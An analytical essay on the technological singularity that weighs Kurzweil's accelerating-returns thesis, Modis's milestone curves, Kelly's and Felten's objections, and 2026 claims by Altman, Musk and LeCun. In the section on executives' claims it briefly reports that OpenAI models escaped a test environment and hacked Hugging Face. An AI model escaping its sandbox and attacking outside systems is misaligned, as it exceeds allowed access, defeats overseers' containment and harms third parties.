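By the same arithmetic, the 21st century should have brought roughly 108 years of progress by the end of 2026, more than five times as much as the entire 20th century, which gave families electric light, antibiotics and air travel. No recorded improvement in health, housing or transport since 2000 comes near that.

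Computing is the strongest evidence for the law, but it has not kept up with the predicted pace either. Kurzweil found that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Had it kept doubling yearly, a dollar would have bought about 2 million times as much arithmetic in 2022 as in 2001. At the average pace since 1946, the gain over those 21 years would be about 2,800-fold.

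### Who chooses the milestones?

For the rest of history, Kurzweil relies on a chart of milestones in *The Singularity Is Near*. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. About two billion years passed between the first living things and complex cells, and 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line.

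Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, asked whether such trends came from connecting an arbitrary selection of events (Lanier, 2000, *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*). Kurzweil responded in the book by combining fifteen lists of events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They all showed the same acceleration.

But people living in the late twentieth century compiled all fifteen lists, and people remember recent events better. Suppose equally important events happen at a steady rate, but people remember one from about 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps between the remembered events are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the chart shows a nearly perfect straight line. A fair test would need lists made in 1800 or 1900.

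The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis supplied much of Kurzweil's data, and in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he admits several weaknesses in it. Only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent, one consisted of his own guesses, and another came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. He also raises the memory problem. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

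Modis sorted 302 events into 28 clusters and assumed that all the clusters were equally important. He defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the years until the next one, so the change is

ΔC = I/Δt,

where I is the same for every milestone and Δt is the wait. The table applies his formula to the dates in his list, with the addition of AI, which he later dated to 2023.

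| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Change, if the Renaissance counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 316 | 1 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1777 | 123 | 2.6 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 | 6.3 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 7 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 11 |

The amount of change the Internet brought therefore depends entirely on what people count as the next milestone. If they count Facebook, the wait is nine years and the Internet's score is 35.

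Modis fitted two curves to the 28 milestones. The exponential curve put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days in 2022, and infinite change within a year after that. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis reported that none of the exponential curve's five milestones had appeared, and concluded that the pace of change was at its peak and would soon fall.

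A year later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet, which makes the S-curve's forecast ten years too late. The exponential did worse. Its forecast was 14 years too early, and it predicted four more milestones that did not happen. His new analysis uses 128 events, 25 of them from a list that ChatGPT supplied and he checked, and puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. That wait would be about as long as the one between the Internet and AI, so the acceleration would be over.

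### Kurzweil's reply

Modis argues more broadly that every natural growth process follows an S-curve. Kurzweil replies, in the same volume as Modis's chapter, that he had made this point himself. He says each method of computing follows an S-curve, but calculations per dollar keep growing because a new method takes over. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

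Computing may have a final limit that is too distant to affect anyone working today. Kurzweil calculates that physics leaves room for computing to improve trillions of times over. If the price of a calculation keeps halving every 22 months, even a trillionfold improvement would take 73 years.

Modis also placed some ceilings far too low. He expected the number of transistors on Intel's chips to grow by less than another eightfold, to fewer than about 25 billion, but each half of Nvidia's Blackwell chip has about 104 billion. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a while at 33 percent of the population, but it was roughly two-thirds by 2022.

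The rest of Kurzweil's reply is weaker. He says that Modis's other examples, such as economic output, population and car accidents, "have nothing to do with my thesis" because they are not information technologies. But in *The Singularity Is Near* he had written that acceleration applies to a wide range of technologies and to their effects, including the size of the economy. His milestone chart also includes walking upright and farming. If the law covers only information technology, it can still be true, but it no longer shows that the rest of human life will speed up.

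In a much shorter reply to Modis, Vernor Vinge said the critical questions were how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires and whether progress will get that far. Progress that levels off just above that requirement would still produce his kind of singularity.

### Always near

Kevin Kelly made a different objection in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argues that exponential growth seems to shoot upward at whatever date the chart ends. He says Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was about to happen.

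An exponential curve seems to shoot up near its end, whatever date it ends on. A quantity that doubles every ten years grows 1,024-fold in a century, and three-quarters of that rise comes in the last 20 years, whether the century ends in 1826, 1926 or 2026. If the doubling continues, a chart redrawn in 2046 will show today's level only a quarter of the way up, on the part that looks nearly flat.

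Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, reaches a similar conclusion in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He writes that exponential growth is ordinary and that computing is remarkable only for how quickly it doubles. A true singularity requires faster-than-exponential growth, which Felten says virtually nothing in nature or human society achieves.

That last claim is too strong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that the world's population growth rate rose from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Such growth is much closer to hyperbolic than to exponential, and Kelly's objection does not apply to it. The table compares an exponential with a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2050.

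| Year | Exponential: yearly growth | Exponential: doubling time | Hyperbola: yearly growth | Hyperbola: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 2% | 35 years | 0.5% | 100 years |
| 1950 | 2% | 35 years | 1% | 50 years |
| 2000 | 2% | 35 years | 2% | 25 years |
| 2040 | 2% | 35 years | 10% | 5 years |
| 2049 | 2% | 35 years | 100% | 6 months |

A hyperbola's growth rate rises toward infinity at a fixed date, so anyone on the curve can calculate that date from the current growth rate. If the date were 2050, a person in 1850 and a person in 2040 would both get 2050. An exponential's growth rate is constant, so it can't be used to calculate such a date. Von Foerster could ask what date Charlemagne would have found only because von Foerster's population curve was hyperbolic. But hyperbolas fail as forecasts because actual growth departs from them before the date arrives, as population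 growth did.

Kelly mixed up the two kinds of growth, partly because Kurzweil did. When the waits between milestones shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite time, so the milestone chart shows hyperbolic growth, not the exponential growth of Kurzweil's theory. The writer Kevin Drum had extended the chart's line to the right and found that it led to a singularity now. In his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid". He was right that the line can't be extended this way, because the axis counts years before the present on a logarithmic scale, which puts the present infinitely far to the right no matter when the chart is drawn.

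Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted the date of the singularity to Modis's milestones instead of assuming it. They found that the number of milestones per year follows 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the year, which puts the singularity in 2029. A second list of events gave 2027. The first formula predicts about five milestones between 1995 and 2026, but Modis counts one.

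One explanation for the pattern assumes that new things come from combining old ones, so the number of possible combinations grows explosively. If time is continuous, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If the system moves in separate steps, each step adds a finite number of new things, so the total is finite at every date. The explanation's proponents advise caution about predicting a singularity from such curves, since real milestones are separate events.

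Kurzweil's best point against Kelly is that the same number of doublings can have very different consequences. When the Internet's forerunner grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growing from 10 million to 80 million also took three doublings and changed the world. An exponential can therefore have an important date, but the date depends on something outside the curve, such as the size of the lake in the story of the lily pads. For AI, it might be when a machine does a job as well as a person at a lower price, which would differ from job to job.

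### Seeing past the horizon

Kurzweil also told Kelly that infinity did not matter, because the singularity is being compared to a black hole's event horizon, and that seeing past it is "difficult rather than impossible". His own experience suggests that how difficult it is depends on who is looking. He ended his first book, written in the 1980s, with machines overtaking people, and he could not see beyond that then. By 2001, after 20 years of thinking about it, he felt able to describe the world afterwards.

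Someone falling into a large enough black hole would feel nothing unusual while crossing the event horizon, and no instrument they carried could detect the moment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this comparison in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, and suggests that people might likewise be unable to tell exactly when they had entered the singularity. If so, someone who says that humanity has already passed the event horizon can't be basing that on anything they have observed.

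Kelly goes further and says that such changes are visible only in retrospect. He imagines someone at a campfire 100,000 years ago announcing to the group that they are talking, and the others asking what he means. His claim fits language, which probably developed over many generations, but it fits the railway between Liverpool and Manchester poorly, because stagecoach owners noticed its effects within a few years.

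Historical horizons also differ from those around black holes because they recede as time passes. People in 1900 could not foresee 1960, but people in 1950 could foresee most of it, much as a sailor who sails toward the horizon sees more sea.

The newsletter writer Blake Elias objects that Vinge's definition, "a point where our models must be discarded", describes something that happens all the time, since scientists discard a model when they find a simpler or more accurate one. He adds that civilisation has already changed in unpredictable ways, and that nobody can say when that began. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally that nobody can predict in detail what people will discover, because doing so would amount to making the discovery now. On that view, every society that learns new things faces an unpredictable future, including those of 1400 and 1800.

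The horizon sense is still useful, because people can measure how far ahead they can predict. A five-day weather forecast is now about as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980, so the horizon for weather has moved outward. For technology and society, researchers could measure how many years ahead informed forecasts still beat a guess that nothing will change. A fall from twenty years to five would be a serious loss of foresight, and a fall to a few months would come close to what Vinge had in mind. Forecasters were badly wrong about AI and mathematics, but they have corrected most such errors within a year or two.

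People can also predict an outcome without being able to predict the details. A club chess player can't predict a strong program's next move but can predict losing to it. Vinge is probably right that people could not follow the reasoning of much cleverer machines, but they might still be able to predict some of the results, such as whether food would be cheap or whether anyone would have a job.

The forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future draws a different lesson from black holes. A traveller approaching a small one would be torn apart before reaching the centre. Similarly, the forecaster worries less about the singularity than about the damage that could happen on the way, such as large numbers of AI agents attacking banks.

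### Four other descriptions

Several writers have described the same period without a sudden rupture, and their descriptions lead to different expectations.

| Description | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping S-curves | Fast change in a few fields at a time, with lulls between | Most fields speeding up together and staying fast |
| Successive growth modes | Little warning, then output doubling within weeks or months | Machines doing most work with no jump in growth |
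| Normal technology | Change spread over decades, with people in control | AI replacing whole occupations within a few years |
| Gentle singularity | Rapid, compounding change that feels ordinary | Hard to say |

Overlapping S-curves fit the past well. Travel speed levelled off with the jet, and when single-processor speed levelled off in the 2000s, chipmakers moved on to many processors side by side. But the S-curve model doesn't predict when the next curve will start or how high it will go, so it can be fitted to almost any history afterwards. Hanson's growth modes give riskier predictions, which are easier to test against the world economy's current doubling time of about 19 years.

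Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest account of AI as a slow-spreading technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They count electricity and the Internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products on them, and the slower work of adopting those products and reorganising around them. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because electric motors were not much better than steam until owners redesigned buildings and jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also expect much human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

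The figures for late 2026 mostly fit this account. About one American employee in six uses AI daily, most companies see no effect on profit, and output is growing at an ordinary rate. Their view of AI's abilities has done less well. They thought AI could far surpass people at few tasks outside games such as chess, and they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Since then AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and won a forecasting contest. The prediction about forecasting now looks doubtful, though one contest does not settle it. Their argument about diffusion does not depend on either point, because the spread of even very capable AI still depends on changes in hospitals, courts and factories.

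Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) holds that progress is rapid but that people experience it as gradual. He describes progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, a point Kelly raised as an objection but Altman presents as an attraction. In the 2030s, he writes, people will still love their families and swim in lakes. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* lists two of the essay's dated predictions, that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026 and that robots would commonly do physical tasks in the real world by 2027. The first has come true, and the second looks doubtful. These predictions can be tested, but the idea of a gentle singularity is harder to test because both ordinary and astonishing days count in its favour.

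Elias proposes replacing the singularity with the question of whether technology would carry on if everyone disappeared, which can be answered at any date. Today data centres would rust, factories would stop, and driverless taxis would run out of charge. He thinks this could soon change. The question is about technology's dependence on people, not the speed of change, but unlike a gentle singularity it gives people something definite to look for.

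### "We're now, like, in the singularity"

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to speak of the singularity in the present tense. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week. On a podcast released on 25 July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We're now, like, in the singularity", and called it the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss, not very seriously, at lunch. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Four days before the podcast's release, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

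ABC News took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself, but according to The Indian Express he also said that no single moment had been the tipping point. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying American coverage, concludes that he uses the word in its broadest sense, for a period of compounding progress. It notes that the classic version would require AI to take over most of the research cycle and to build each stronger successor in less time, and that no benchmark shows this happening. Altman is not using the horizon sense, because he calls what is coming hugely positive, and he would have no grounds for that if he couldn't foresee it. His claim is closest to a gradual break in living conditions, most of which is still a forecast.

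IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that, after the announcement, prediction market traders gave only an 11 percent chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in general) by the end of the year. On most accounts, such AI would come before a singularity.

Others objected to the word itself. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called such talk "made up", and Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined their terms. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft blamed the Hugging Face hack on a badly isolated test, which he called incompetence on both sides. He is right that an escape from a badly isolated test is weak evidence of a turning point in history, although planning the escape took some ability.

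Elon Musk declared the singularity's arrival in January and again in the summer. On 22 November, two days after the announcement that Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that the post named no model and offered no specific evidence. Musk seems to mean Vinge's version, in which superhuman intelligence is the essence of the event, so his claim has a clearer test than Altman's.

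Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered the same day. He wrote that AI still can't drive a car everywhere and in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots can't match an eight-year-old or even a cat. "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence," he added, as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Readers replied that the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis carry passengers today. These taxis crash less often than human drivers do on city streets. But California had barred Waymo from freeways eleven days before LeCun's post, which supports his point that AI can't yet drive everywhere.

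Paid work at a computer is better evidence against Musk than driving or cats. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to far surpass people in all intellectual activities, and driving is arguably not an intellectual activity. On freelance computer projects, a leading model matched or beat a professional less than one time in six. Musk was judging AI by its best result and LeCun by its worst. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, University of Sydney professors quoted in The Week, think that ranking machines against people makes no sense, because there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing.
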